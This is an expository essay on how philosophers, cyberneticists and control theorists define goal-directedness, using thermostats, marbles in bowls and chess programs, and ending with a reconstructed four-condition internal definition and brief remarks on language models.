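# Defining goal-directedness in artificial agents without reference to knowledge or environment

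## What does it mean to define a goal without mentioning knowledge or environment?

A thermostat keeps a room near the temperature on its dial. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Philosophers and AI researchers call a system goal-directed if it has a goal, but they have found it hard to define the term in a way that classifies these three systems correctly. All three reach the same kind of end from many different starting points, so that alone cannot be what it means to have a goal.

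Most people would say that the chess program has a goal (winning) and that the marble does not. The thermostat is harder to classify. In *Teleology*, a philosophical book on goals and functions, Tugby (2024) counts the thermostats in his home as "arguably" goal-directed. Several differences between the chess program and the marble could matter. The program is more complicated, and it contains something that specifies a won game, whereas nothing in the marble specifies the bottom of the bowl. The program also has information about its situation, because it keeps a record of the board. A thermostat's dial setting is a specification of sorts, but its only information is a single temperature reading.

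AI researchers usually define goals in terms of both the system's environment and its knowledge. In *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), goals express situations in the environment that must be met. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) gives the standard mathematical version, which uses the set S of all possible states of the environment, including the agent, and a utility function u that assigns each state a number. A rational agent in state s<sub>i</sub> acts to reach some state s<sub>j</sub> with u(s<sub>j</sub>) > u(s<sub>i</sub>), but it can examine only a subset of S, whose extent depends partly on what it knows about the world. A definition that mentions neither knowledge nor environment cannot use S or anything the agent knows about S. It can refer only to the inside of the system, either to an internal condition, meaning a state that plays a specified part in producing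 behaviour, or to the system's control organisation, meaning the way some of its parts govern the rest.

### Having a goal, what the goal is, and attaining it

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C in January and leaves the window open. The heating runs all night, but the room never gets above 14 °C. If thermostats have goals at all, this one still has a goal. Its goal content, the outcome that would meet the goal, is a room at 20 °C. Success means actually attaining that outcome, which the open window and the cold weather prevent.

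*What is an intelligent system?* distinguishes achievement goals, such as a self-driving car's destination, which the car discards on arrival, from maintenance goals, such as a thermostat's acceptable temperature range. A third kind of goal, such as keeping a route short, never counts as satisfied and serves only to rank the alternatives.

The open window shows that a system can have a goal without achieving it. A system can also reach an outcome without having it as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze where a black hole has replaced the cheese. Whichever way the mouse turns, it ends up in the black hole. A mouse wandering at random gets there as reliably as one that is trying to, so arriving is no evidence that the mouse was trying.

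A system's own goal also differs from the function of one of its parts. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat has the function of gauging temperature. Coat pegs and fridge magnets also have functions when people use them, but as Tugby points out in *Teleology*, they are too simple to have goals. On the account he favours, an item performs a function when it contributes causally to a goal of some system. Functions then presuppose goals, but an item with a function, such as the metal strip or the routine that scores positions in a chess program, need not have a goal itself.

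A system does not acquire a goal just because people put it to use. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau (1992) describes people who measure how stable a surface is by placing a bowl on it and watching a marble inside. The marble now contributes to their goal, but it moves exactly as it did before. Bedau goes further, arguing that the marble and bowl on their own lack a goal at least partly because they benefit nobody, and that a system's causal workings alone cannot settle whether it is goal-directed. If he is right, no purely internal definition can succeed.

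Designers' intentions are also a poor guide to a machine's goals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, repeats an example from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, in which an engineer builds a weapon that, contrary to the engineer's intentions, hunts down innocent people. The engineer's intention did not give the weapon the corresponding goal. A system that came together by accident could arguably have a goal if its organisation were right. Even if designers' intentions did match machines' goals, appealing to those intentions would explain one purposive notion with another.

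### Three kinds of definition

One family of definitions is based on how a system behaves in its surroundings. On these definitions, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points (plasticity) and compensates when something disturbs it on the way (persistence). Tugby's example is a falcon, which heads for its prey from wherever in the field it starts and adjusts its flight when the prey moves. An observer can test for both properties without looking inside the system, which is an advantage, especially with animals. But the marble also has both properties, since it returns to the bottom of the bowl whichever side you push it up.

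Another family of definitions looks at a system's internal make-up. In *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky discusses an agent called Builder, which stacks blocks into a tower and rebuilds it whenever someone knocks it down. Minsky would not say that Builder wants a tower unless it contains "something like an image or a description of a tower". The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked instead at how a system's parts are organised, and held that a ball rolling in a bowl only looks goal-directed. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, summarise his contrasting example of a homing torpedo. When the target ship moves, the angle of the sound field changes, and several parts of the torpedo interact in a coordinated way to turn the rudder.

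The remaining family defines goals by how useful it is to interpret a system as having them. Its best-known source is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a formal measure. The measure applies to a decision D, such as the turns a mouse makes in a maze, and a utility function U, such as one that rewards reaching the cheese. D is goal-directed with respect to U to the extent that the hypothesis "D is optimising U" predicts D well. The score is lowest for random turns and highest when the mouse always takes the one best turn. Rajcic and Søgaard classify this measure as a behavioural definition, which is reasonable because all the evidence it uses is behaviour.

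On the interpretive view, there may be no further fact to discover about whether a system has goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes the intentional stance as roughly the claim that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Minsky comes close to this view, although he demands an inner description. He notes that the physicist d'Alembert could predict a rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a device that works to reduce its own energy, and he calls it futile to ask whether such devices "really" want anything.

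Bedau objects to a cruder version of this view, on which a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. Goals would then depend on the existence of humans, and undiscovered organisms would have none. A marble would also have a goal if somebody cared whether it returned to the bottom of its bowl, which is absurd. These objections are weaker against definitions based on predictive usefulness, because an interpretation can be useful for prediction whether or not anyone adopts it.

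Of the three families, only definitions by internal make-up have much chance of leaving out both knowledge and environment. Starting points and disturbances are features of the environment, and Dennett's strategy attributes beliefs along with desires.

### Why leave them out, and how completely

The motive is that goals seem to survive changes that would destroy them if they depended on surroundings or knowledge. A homing missile that chases a decoy still has the goal of destroying its target. Scientists can spend years looking for a chemical element that does not exist. If someone takes a thermostat off the wall and puts it in a drawer, its dial still points to 20 °C. By contrast, Tugby remarks that the marble does nothing to get back into the bowl once it is taken out, which suggests that whatever directed it to the bottom belonged to the bowl at least as much as to the marble.

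How much a definition must leave out is a separate matter, and each of the two restrictions has a weaker and a stronger version.

The environment is everything outside the system's boundary that affects its inputs or that its outputs affect. The weaker version of leaving it out excludes only the system's actual surroundings. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We can still say that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse, because it would chase and catch one if one appeared. This definition doesn't require a real mouse, but it does rely on an imagined one. The stronger version excludes imagined surroundings as well. For a thermostat, the weaker version permits "it would switch the heating on if the room were cold", while the stronger permits only something like "it contains a setting with which another part compares incoming signals".

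Even the stronger version restricts only the conditions for having a goal. The goal can still be about the outside world, as a wish for cheese is about cheese. It is less clear whether facts internal to a system can determine what its goal is about. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and they conclude that the external environment partly defines a goal. If they are right, internal facts might determine that a system has a goal but not which goal it has.

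Knowledge here means internal information about how things are or what actions bring about. Under the weaker of two restrictions, a definition may require beliefs but not true beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this version. An agent navigating a grid may fail to reach its destination and still act sensibly given its mistaken picture of the grid, so the paper decodes that picture from the model's internal activity and judges the agent's moves against it. The stronger restriction rules out requiring any information at all, including beliefs, sensor readings and a world model (an internal structure from which a system can predict how its surroundings will respond). A thermostat whose sensor reads too high is no problem for the weaker restriction, which allows false information. If the sensor is disconnected, however,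 the thermostat has no reading to compare with its setting, and it is not obvious whether it still has a goal.

The two restrictions are independent. A definition might require an agent to have beliefs, true or false, without mentioning its environment. Under both restrictions, an agent can still have knowledge and an environment. A chess program, for example, may know a great deal about chess but have its goal because of something other than that knowledge.

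### What a definition has to get right

Any definition of goal-directedness should exclude the marble. Systems that settle into an equilibrium are very common, and Bedau reports that Nagel himself conceded that a concept covering nearly all processes would be superfluous. Tugby is less sure that the marble should be excluded. Behavioural theorists already accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so they could say that the marble has very little of it and the homing missile has a lot. That reply is reasonable, but they would still need a principled reason for placing the marble near the bottom of the scale.

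A definition should also allow for failure, including permanent failure, since some machines overshoot their target every time and never recover. Defective systems are even harder for behavioural definitions to handle because, as Bedau observes, they pursue the wrong state plastically and persistently. For example, a thermostat set to 20 °C whose sensor reads three degrees too high will keep the room at 17 °C despite draughts, so judged by behaviour alone, its goal is 17 °C.

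The measure of goal-directedness that MacDermott and colleagues propose does badly on unattainable goals. They prove that, by this measure, a system can never be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect. This gives the right answer for a stone, which cannot move towards cheese or away from it. But Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a hungry mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so the mouse scores zero however diligently it searches.

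The definition must also distinguish one goal from another. Scheffler's cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go for a bowl of cream, and its crouching fits either goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add the problem of how specifically to describe a goal. Winning a tennis match is one goal and winning it by a certain margin is another, and in general it is hard to distinguish a goal described by n conditions from one described by the same n and one more. No definition can be expected to settle every such case, but it should at least distinguish a goal of 20 °C from a goal of 17 °C.

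Finally, the definition must not use the notion it is supposed to explain. A dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door might be said to have the goal of getting out because it would leave if the door opened. This definition fails if there is a deep freeze outside, since the dog would feel the cold and stay. Adding "provided its goal did not change" fixes the problem only by using the word "goal". Adding "in ideal conditions" is circular too, though less openly, because the ideal conditions are just those in which nothing alters or thwarts the dog's goal. Adding "provided there are no obstacles" makes the definition trivial if an obstacle is whatever stops the dog from leaving. Internal definitions run a similar risk. Minsky requires a description of a "wanted" state, but a system could also contain descriptions of states it avoids or merely considers. To pick out the wanted one, he adds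 a mechanism that persists until the outcome is achieved, and whether a tower has been built depends on the blocks outside the system.

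## How do cybernetics and control theory define a goal?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its founders wanted a concept of purpose that applied as readily to a missile as to a cat. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their first paper on the subject to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. The device was supposed to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

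### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by a series of divisions, deliberately ignoring the internal structure of the behaving object. They defined output as any change an object produces in its surroundings, input as any external event that modifies the object, and behaviour as any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. The environment is therefore part of their definitions before purpose is introduced.

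"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) first divides behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as with a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which the paper defines as an end state where the object has a "definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it ends up where the ship is. A clock is not purposeful, even though people design clocks for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because it can just as well be fired at random.

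Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses a purpose, and the muscles then contract without the person commanding each one. The purpose of a voluntary act, they wrote, is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. This defence is hard to reconcile with their method, because such a fact would concern processes inside the person, which the method leaves out. They also called the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful, even though this property consists in a relation to a ship.

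Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by whether feedback controls it, and called only the feedback-controlled kind "teleological". By feedback they meant negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal governs what the object does next. Engineers also use the word for positive feedback, in which some of a machine's output returns as input and amplifies the signal. In their example, a snake's strike at a frog is purposeful without feedback, because the strike is over before a signal could travel from the eye to the muscles. Yet in the same passage they suggested that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, since signals from the goal are necessary at some time. This is consistent with the snake example only if the signals that aimed the snake before it struck count as feedback.

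Some feedback systems also predict. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the stone and the target. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, since a scent gives it information about space but not time. Under this classification, a system needs very little knowledge to have a purpose, and although it must receive signals from the goal, it does not need to predict anything.

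Feedback does not guarantee that a machine reaches its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots when the light changes direction. The overshoot produces a stronger signal the other way, the machine swings back too far, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water. Their hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

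### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers tried to replace "may be interpreted" with something exact. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a relation he called directive correlation, which holds between a response R and a state of the surroundings E, relative to a later outcome G. Some earlier event must influence both R and E, and if that event had been different, R and E would both have been different in such a way that G still came about. Suppose a mouse bolts to the left and a cat runs left and catches it. The mouse's initial direction determined both where the mouse was a second later and which way the cat ran. If the mouse had gone right, the cat would have gone right too and still caught it. Sommerhoff also required that mismatched pairs of R and E fail to produce G, as when the cat runs right after the mouse has gone left and misses it. This requirement excludes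 the mouse in the maze with a black hole, whose turns do not have to match anything.

Ernest Nagel's version, which he called the system-property view, uses two properties, plasticity and persistence. Bedau illustrates it with the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood, and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and together they bring the concentration back. The system is plastic because it can return to 90% from above or below and through different combinations of the two rates. It is persistent because, within limits, it compensates for whatever pushes the concentration away from 90%.

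As Tugby explains, theorists of this kind regarded goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property that a system has because of its intrinsic organisation, whatever its history. Nagel's definition is still not purely internal, because he specified that organisation by how it responds to disturbances, most of which come from outside the system. Sommerhoff's definition depends on the environment more explicitly, because it includes an environmental term, E.

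Biologists and philosophers still use these criteria. *Mind Everywhere*, which argues that groups of cells have goals, requires only persistence and plasticity for the lower forms of intelligence. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) takes both features from Nagel and defines persistence as a tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation. Its "field theory" gives the environment a bigger role than Nagel did. For example, it holds that when a beetle steers by polarised light, the light directs the beetle.

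### The marble and the pendulum

A marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent, and so is a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. One response is to accept that both are goal-directed. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes simple homeostatic circuits, such as a thermostat's, as a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, and adds that a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics. This is consistent, but it gives up the distinction the definition was meant to draw.

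Nagel himself replied that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread apart and reduce the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. No law of nature connects the two, and they correspond only because of how the machine is built.

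Bedau considered several readings of this condition, and each one fails. If it requires only that two independent variables affect the system, then most real pendulums satisfy it. A pendulum on a rubber band does, for example, because the local temperature changes the length of the band and gravity does not determine the temperature. If it requires two independent restoring forces, then a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath satisfies it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, since gravity and magnetism are not coordinated. But it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

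Another reading requires the restoring forces to be independent of the forces that deflect the system. This excludes the pendulums, but also every goal-directed system in good working order, because its restoring forces match the deflecting ones. Nagel therefore made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. Bedau replied that this exception makes the marble count as goal-directed again. If the bowl is smashed, the marble no longer rolls back to the middle, so the match between push and return depends on the structure of the bowl, just as the engine's steady speed depends on the governor.

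Making the causal connections more complicated does not give a system a goal either. Bedau describes a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon and coupled to a second pendulum, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This system has no goal despite its complexity, which leads Bedau to the view that a goal-directed system must benefit someone or something.

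However, the governor differs from the marble in a bowl more than Bedau allows. An engineer can disconnect the governor and still have a working engine and a separate pair of spinning arms. The arms only measure the wheel's speed and pass the result on; they do not help drive the wheel. Nothing in the bowl measures the marble's position, and breaking the bowl removes the surface that pushes the marble back. Nagel's example contains a good distinction between regulation by a measuring part and mere settling, but the appeal to independent variables does not capture it.

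The first division in the 1943 classification also excludes the marble. When you push it up the side, it rolls back with the energy you gave it, so its behaviour is passive, like that of the thrown stone. The same test excludes ordinary pendulums. It doesn't exclude a candle flame, which burns its own wax and recovers its shape after a draught, though few people would say that the flame has the goal of being that shape.

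### The empty mousehole

These definitions admit too much, as the marble shows, but they also leave out cases they ought to include. Israel Scheffler's example is a cat waiting at a mousehole from which no mouse comes. On the 1943 definition, the cat's goal would be a correlation with a mouse, but there is no mouse. There are therefore no signals from the goal, and no distance from it to serve as the error. The same problem arises for a target-seeking torpedo in an empty sea.

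Accounts based on plasticity and persistence do no better if they rely on a record of success. The philosopher Lowell Nissen, whom Tugby quotes, calls these "trial and success" theories. An observer who has watched many cats catch mice may infer this cat's goal, but some systems, like the machine that always overshoots, rarely or never reach their goals. If the accounts don't require success, they give no way to choose among the several goals that fit the cat's crouching.

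Tugby shows that the obvious fix, defining the cat's goal by what it would do if a mouse appeared, has the same problem as older attempts in metaphysics to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen in certain conditions.

Defining a live wire as one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it fails in a case imagined by the philosopher C. B. Martin, where a device cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until then, yet current would never flow. In Tugby's equivalent, a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner offers it some salmon just as the mouse appears. The cat loses interest in the mouse, so it is false that the cat would have caught it, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse. Nissen had already described a person who means to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating, and another who means to lift a heavy weight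 but would pull a muscle at once.

David Lewis tried to save the definitions of dispositions by considering what would happen if the object kept, for long enough, the internal property that causes the effect. For the cat, the condition is that it would catch a mouse if one appeared and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties in the meantime. The salmon is then irrelevant, because it works by changing the cat.

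Surroundings can also interfere with a disposition without changing the internal state of the thing that has it. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent one by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium. Tugby finds a parallel in a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but regularly only wounds them. If the prey cast unusual shadows that disorientated it, the bird would fail to make the kill even though its inner state was the same.

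The same bird also leads to the opposite error. In every encounter the bird would persistently do things that end in a wounded victim, so the analysis assigns it the goal of wounding. Lewis himself had noticed that a styrofoam dish might break whenever anyone struck it because a person nearby hates the noise and tears the dish apart, but that would not make the dish fragile. Scheffler's bowl of cream is another example of the error, since the cat isn't crouching there for cream.

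Tugby does not claim to have proved that every counterfactual definition must fail, but he thinks their record is poor enough to justify trying something else, and he prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real power of the system. Lewis's repair is instructive for an internal definition because, as far as it works, it does so by referring to an internal property that stays the same while the surroundings vary. The phrase "certain psychological and physical properties" is only a placeholder for that property. If someone could identify it, the definition might no longer need the imagined mouse, and the shadows and the salmon would no longer matter.

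### The reference value

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback loops, has a candidate for that property. Take a heater whose output rises in proportion to how far the room is below the setting. (Most household thermostats only switch the heating on and off, which complicates the sums without changing the point.) Let r be the reference value, set on the dial, and let p be the temperature signal from the sensor. Let u be the number of degrees by which the heater warms the room, and d the temperature the room would have with no heating. The gain k says how strongly the heater responds to a given shortfall. Two equations describe the loop:

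u = k(r − p)

p = u + d

The first describes the controller and the second describes the room. Putting the first into the second gives p = k(r − p) + d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + k) = kr + d, and so the loop settles at

p = (kr + d)/(1 + k)

With a gain of 50, the results are as follows.

| Setting r | Unheated temperature d | Heater's contribution u | Sensed temperature p |
|---|---|---|---|
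| 20 | 5 | 14.71 | 19.71 |
| 20 | 15 | 4.90 | 19.90 |
| 30 | 5 | 24.51 | 29.51 |

When the weather warms by ten degrees, the sensed temperature rises by only 0.2 degrees, because the heater cuts its contribution by 9.8. Turning the dial up by ten degrees raises the sensed temperature by 9.8. In general, p changes by 1/(1 + k) of any change in d and by k/(1 + k) of any change in r. As the gain k grows, the first fraction approaches zero and the second approaches one. With no gain, p equals d and the dial has no effect.

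The argument for placing the goal in the reference value, r, is that r is the variable that determines where the temperature ends up. The weather hardly affects the final temperature. The heater's output varies a great deal, but in whatever way keeps p close to r, which is the old idea of reaching the same end by different means.

William T. Powers built a psychology on this analysis in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). In his perceptual control theory, organisms vary their actions to keep their perceptions near internal reference values. Rosenblueth and colleagues, in their 1943 paper, had instead put the goal outside the system, in a relation to a ship or a light, and described signals as coming "from the goal". For Powers, the goal is already in the system when the perception arrives from outside.

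Powers also explained where reference values come from. He arranged control systems in a hierarchy, in which the output of a higher system sets the reference of a lower one. For example, when a person who feels cold turns up the thermostat, one loop controls how warm the person feels by adjusting the reference value r of the thermostat's loop. *Agency* (2024) describes a similar hierarchy, which runs from reflexes up to a system that it calls the Self. It equates goals with setpoints, another word for reference values, and has higher modules determine them. If every reference needed a higher system to set it, there would be an infinite regress, so at least some references must exist without one, whether evolution, a manufacturer or an accident put them in place.

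The reference value still identifies the goal when the system fails to reach it. In the room with the open window, p never got above 14 °C, but r was still 20. The same is true when the system overshoots. The formula for p assumes that the loop settles, and a loop that reacts too abruptly never does. If the heater sets its output from the last reading and the full effect shows up in the next one, each deviation from the settled value is 50 times the previous one and in the opposite direction. To settle, a heater with this gain must move its output less than about 4% of the way to its newly computed value at each step. With a badly adjusted heater, the temperature would swing more and more widely until the heater reached the limits of its power, but r would still be the temperature set on the dial.

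Scheffler's cat is a harder case because nobody has found the relevant setting in a cat. The control-theoretic view is easier to apply to two hypothetical robots that crouch in front of mouseholes. One compares its sensor signals with a stored pattern for a caught mouse, and the other compares them with a pattern for a bowl of cream. If no mouse or cream appears and the robots behave identically, they still have different goals on this view because they have different reference values.

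Equations of this kind also fit the marble. Near the bottom of the bowl, the force on a marble at position x is roughly c(b − x), where b is the position of the bottom and c depends on how steep the sides are. This has the same form as k(r − p). If you press steadily on the marble with a force F, it comes to rest at b + F/c, which is close to b in a steep bowl. The algebra alone therefore cannot separate a thermostat from a marble, but the parts that the letters stand for can. In the heater, r is the state of a dial, which someone can change while leaving everything else as it was, and p is a signal about the temperature, distinct from the temperature itself. In the bowl, x is the marble's position, and b cannot change unless someone moves or reshapes the bowl. Nagel's governor suggested this distinction, and a definition can exclude the marble by requiring a separate reference and a separate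 signal.

### Finding out what a system controls

Powers proposed a procedure, usually called the test for the controlled variable, for when you cannot open the system to look for its reference value. You guess which variable the system controls, work out how a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change, and then apply the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than predicted, and the system's own actions account for the difference, you keep the guess. In the example above, you would raise the unheated temperature by ten degrees and find that the room warmed by only 0.2. Finally, you block the system's sensor. If control doesn't fail, the system was not controlling that variable. The marble cannot pass this last step because it has no sensor to block.

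Powers turned the test into a game. One player arranges four coins on a table so that they satisfy a secret condition. The other tries to discover the condition by moving the coins. If a move breaks the condition, the first player corrects it, and otherwise says there is no error. A straight line of coins might satisfy "in a line", "equally spaced" or "heads up", so the second player has to devise moves that would break one condition but not the others. The game is a practical way to narrow down the goals that fit the same behaviour, but it can't eliminate every alternative, because two conditions may give the same result for every move tried.

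The test requires disturbing a system's surroundings, so you cannot carry it out on a thermostat in a drawer or a cat with nothing in front of it. Strictly, this requirement concerns how we find out what a system's goal is. Doctors may need a thermometer to detect a fever, but thermometers are no part of what a fever is. A defender of the internal view can likewise argue that the disturbances reveal a reference value that was already there.

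That defence only partly succeeds, because whether something is a reference value also depends on the surroundings. Of the two equations, only u = k(r − p) describes the controller. It still holds in the drawer, where the thermostat cannot affect the temperature. But with r fixed, it is just a rule for turning an input into an output. It gives negative feedback only when combined with p = u + d, in which more heating raises the reading.

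Suppose an installer connects the same controller to an air conditioner by mistake. The second equation becomes p = −u + d. When the room is below 20 °C, the controller increases its output, the air conditioner cools the room further, and the temperature moves away from the setting until the machine reaches its limit. The controller itself has not changed. Either it still has the goal of 20 °C and is failing badly, or r was a goal only as long as the wiring was right. The first answer is more natural, since we would say that someone had wired the thermostat wrongly. But calling the wiring wrong presupposes a correct connection, and so far only facts about rooms and heaters, or about what the manufacturer intended, determine which connection is correct.

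So control theory provides a state inside the system that explains where the system is heading, but the theory identifies that state by its role in a loop that passes through the environment. In the terms introduced earlier, it clearly satisfies the weaker restriction, which rules out only the system's actual surroundings. To satisfy the stronger one, somebody would have to say what makes r a reference value using only the controller's side of the loop. Knowledge has not disappeared either. The sensor signal p is information about how things are, though very little of it, and the controller has no model of the room. (A result called the good regulator theorem bears on whether good controllers can do without one.)

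### Thermostats and language models

If a reference value in a feedback loop is enough for having a goal, a thermostat has one. The psychologist Michael Tomasello is the most prominent recent defender of feedback control as the basis of agency. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he writes that nature builds some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation and then monitor whether their behaviour is working. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he argues that AI research could benefit from studying the increasingly complex architectures that evolved on the way to human beings.

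The second paper is reputed to make a blunter claim, that thermostats are goal-directed and large language models are not. The evidence that Tomasello holds this view is poor. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* attributes it to him, on the grounds that a thermostat compares what it senses with a target and acts to reduce the difference. But You On AI Field Guide's *Michael Tomasello*, on the same website, describes him as calling language models "stimulus-driven" and more like a thermostat than a biological agent. These two accounts of thermostats contradict each other. The paper's abstract mentions neither thermostats nor language models.

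His earlier work used a thermostat as an example. Commenting on that work, Perner and Doherty pointed out that one can describe an organism as having a goal even if it doesn't explicitly represent the goal, as with plants that turn towards the light. But his general account of agency requires more than a thermostat has. A passage from his book, quoted in emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, combines feedback control with "informed decision-making and behavioral self-monitoring". A thermostat makes no decision beyond switching on or off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which scores kinds of system on a list of features of agency, gives a thermostat only partial credit even for feedback. A thermostat senses the effect of its own switching, but the paper defines feedback as more than a control loop.

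The claim about language models needs its own argument, and calling them "stimulus-driven" is a weak one, because a heater with a fixed setting also responds to each reading by a fixed rule. The heater is a control system because its output changes its next reading. The output of a language model also changes its next input when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. If the two differ, the difference must be in whether anything inside the model serves as the reference signal r.

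Tests of performance do not show whether a model contains anything like a reference value. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how far models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their capabilities towards a given goal. They inferred each model's abilities from subtasks, so that they could tell a lack of ability from a failure to apply it. Goal-directedness in this sense was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance, and most of the models did not fully use their abilities. But the researchers supplied the goal, so a model could do well on this measure whether or not it contained a reference value.

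## Which internal condition could amount to having a goal?

If a definition of goal-directedness refers to neither environment nor knowledge, whatever makes a thermostat's dial setting a goal must lie inside the thermostat and cannot include the feedback loop through the room.

No published definition seems to say outright which internal condition amounts to having a goal. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a book about an AI reasoning system called NARS, comes closest. It defines a goal as an "internal regularity" that describes a stable state of the system or the direction in which it is developing. This mentions neither knowledge nor environment, but it doesn't explain when a regularity counts as describing a state. Without that explanation, a marble in a bowl seems to have a goal, because the curve of the bowl is a regularity that fixes where the marble comes to rest. In NARS, a goal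 is a statement that the system attempts to realise, but "attempts" is about as hard to define as "goal".

The definition below is therefore a reconstruction. It combines elements from several authors, none of whom puts it in this form. A system has a goal if it contains a state that meets four conditions:

1. Independence: the state can vary independently of the system's current input.
2. Comparison: the state governs the system's output because some part of the system compares signals with it, or uses it to select among options.
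3. Redirection: changing this state and nothing else redirects the system's behaviour in a systematic way.
4. Stopping point: the state fixes, in terms of the system's own signals, when the activity it drives would stop or be at its least.

A thermostat's dial setting meets all four. The dial stays at 20 whether the room is warm or cold. A switch compares the setting with the bend of a metal strip. If you turn the dial to 17 and change nothing else, the heating switches off at a reading three degrees lower. The setting also fixes the reading at which the heating stops. All of this remains true when the thermostat is in a drawer with no heater to operate.

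The bend of the thermostat's strip fails the independence condition because it follows the temperature. The condition is meant to separate a system's goal from its reading of how things are. The philosopher Aaron Sloman also used a thermostat to draw this distinction in *The Mind as a Control System* (1993). He treated a mind as a collection of control states, internal states that help to govern behaviour, and called some of them belief-like and others desire-like. The strip's curvature is belief-like because it changes to match the temperature, while the setting is desire-like because it stays fixed and the device acts to reduce the difference between the two.

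A state can meet the independence condition even if it came from an input. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, gives the example of a car's cruise control. The driver reaches 65 miles per hour and presses the "set" button, and that speed becomes the system's goal. The stored value stays the same while the speedometer reading goes up and down.

Language models are harder to classify. Suppose someone tells a model to book a flight. The model computes each new word from the whole conversation so far, so the instruction is part of its input every time. The instruction is an internal state only if the system includes the stored conversation, where it persists as new messages arrive, and not if the system is the model alone. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for the goal in the model's internal computations, on the grounds that models learn to mimic human text and so will appear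 to pursue goals whether or not they have them.

### The marble, the torpedo and the chess program

For the marble, the best candidate for a goal is the shape of the bowl. Pushing the marble doesn't change the bowl, so the shape is independent of the input. The shape also meets the redirection condition, since moving the bowl's lowest point changes where the marble comes to rest. It fails the comparison condition because nothing in the bowl measures the marble's position.

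One sign of this is that you can fool a thermostat but not a marble in a bowl. If you hold a match under the thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off in a cold room, because the reading is separate from the room's temperature. The marble's only possible reading is its own position, so changing the reading means actually moving the marble. Because the bowl has no signals, it also has no stopping point in the required sense.

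Some biologists and philosophers would not want to exclude such cases. *Agency as Internal Control* treats even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, and holds that internal hierarchical structure matters only for agency. This moves the internal requirement from goal-directedness to agency, but we still have to specify which internal structure matters.

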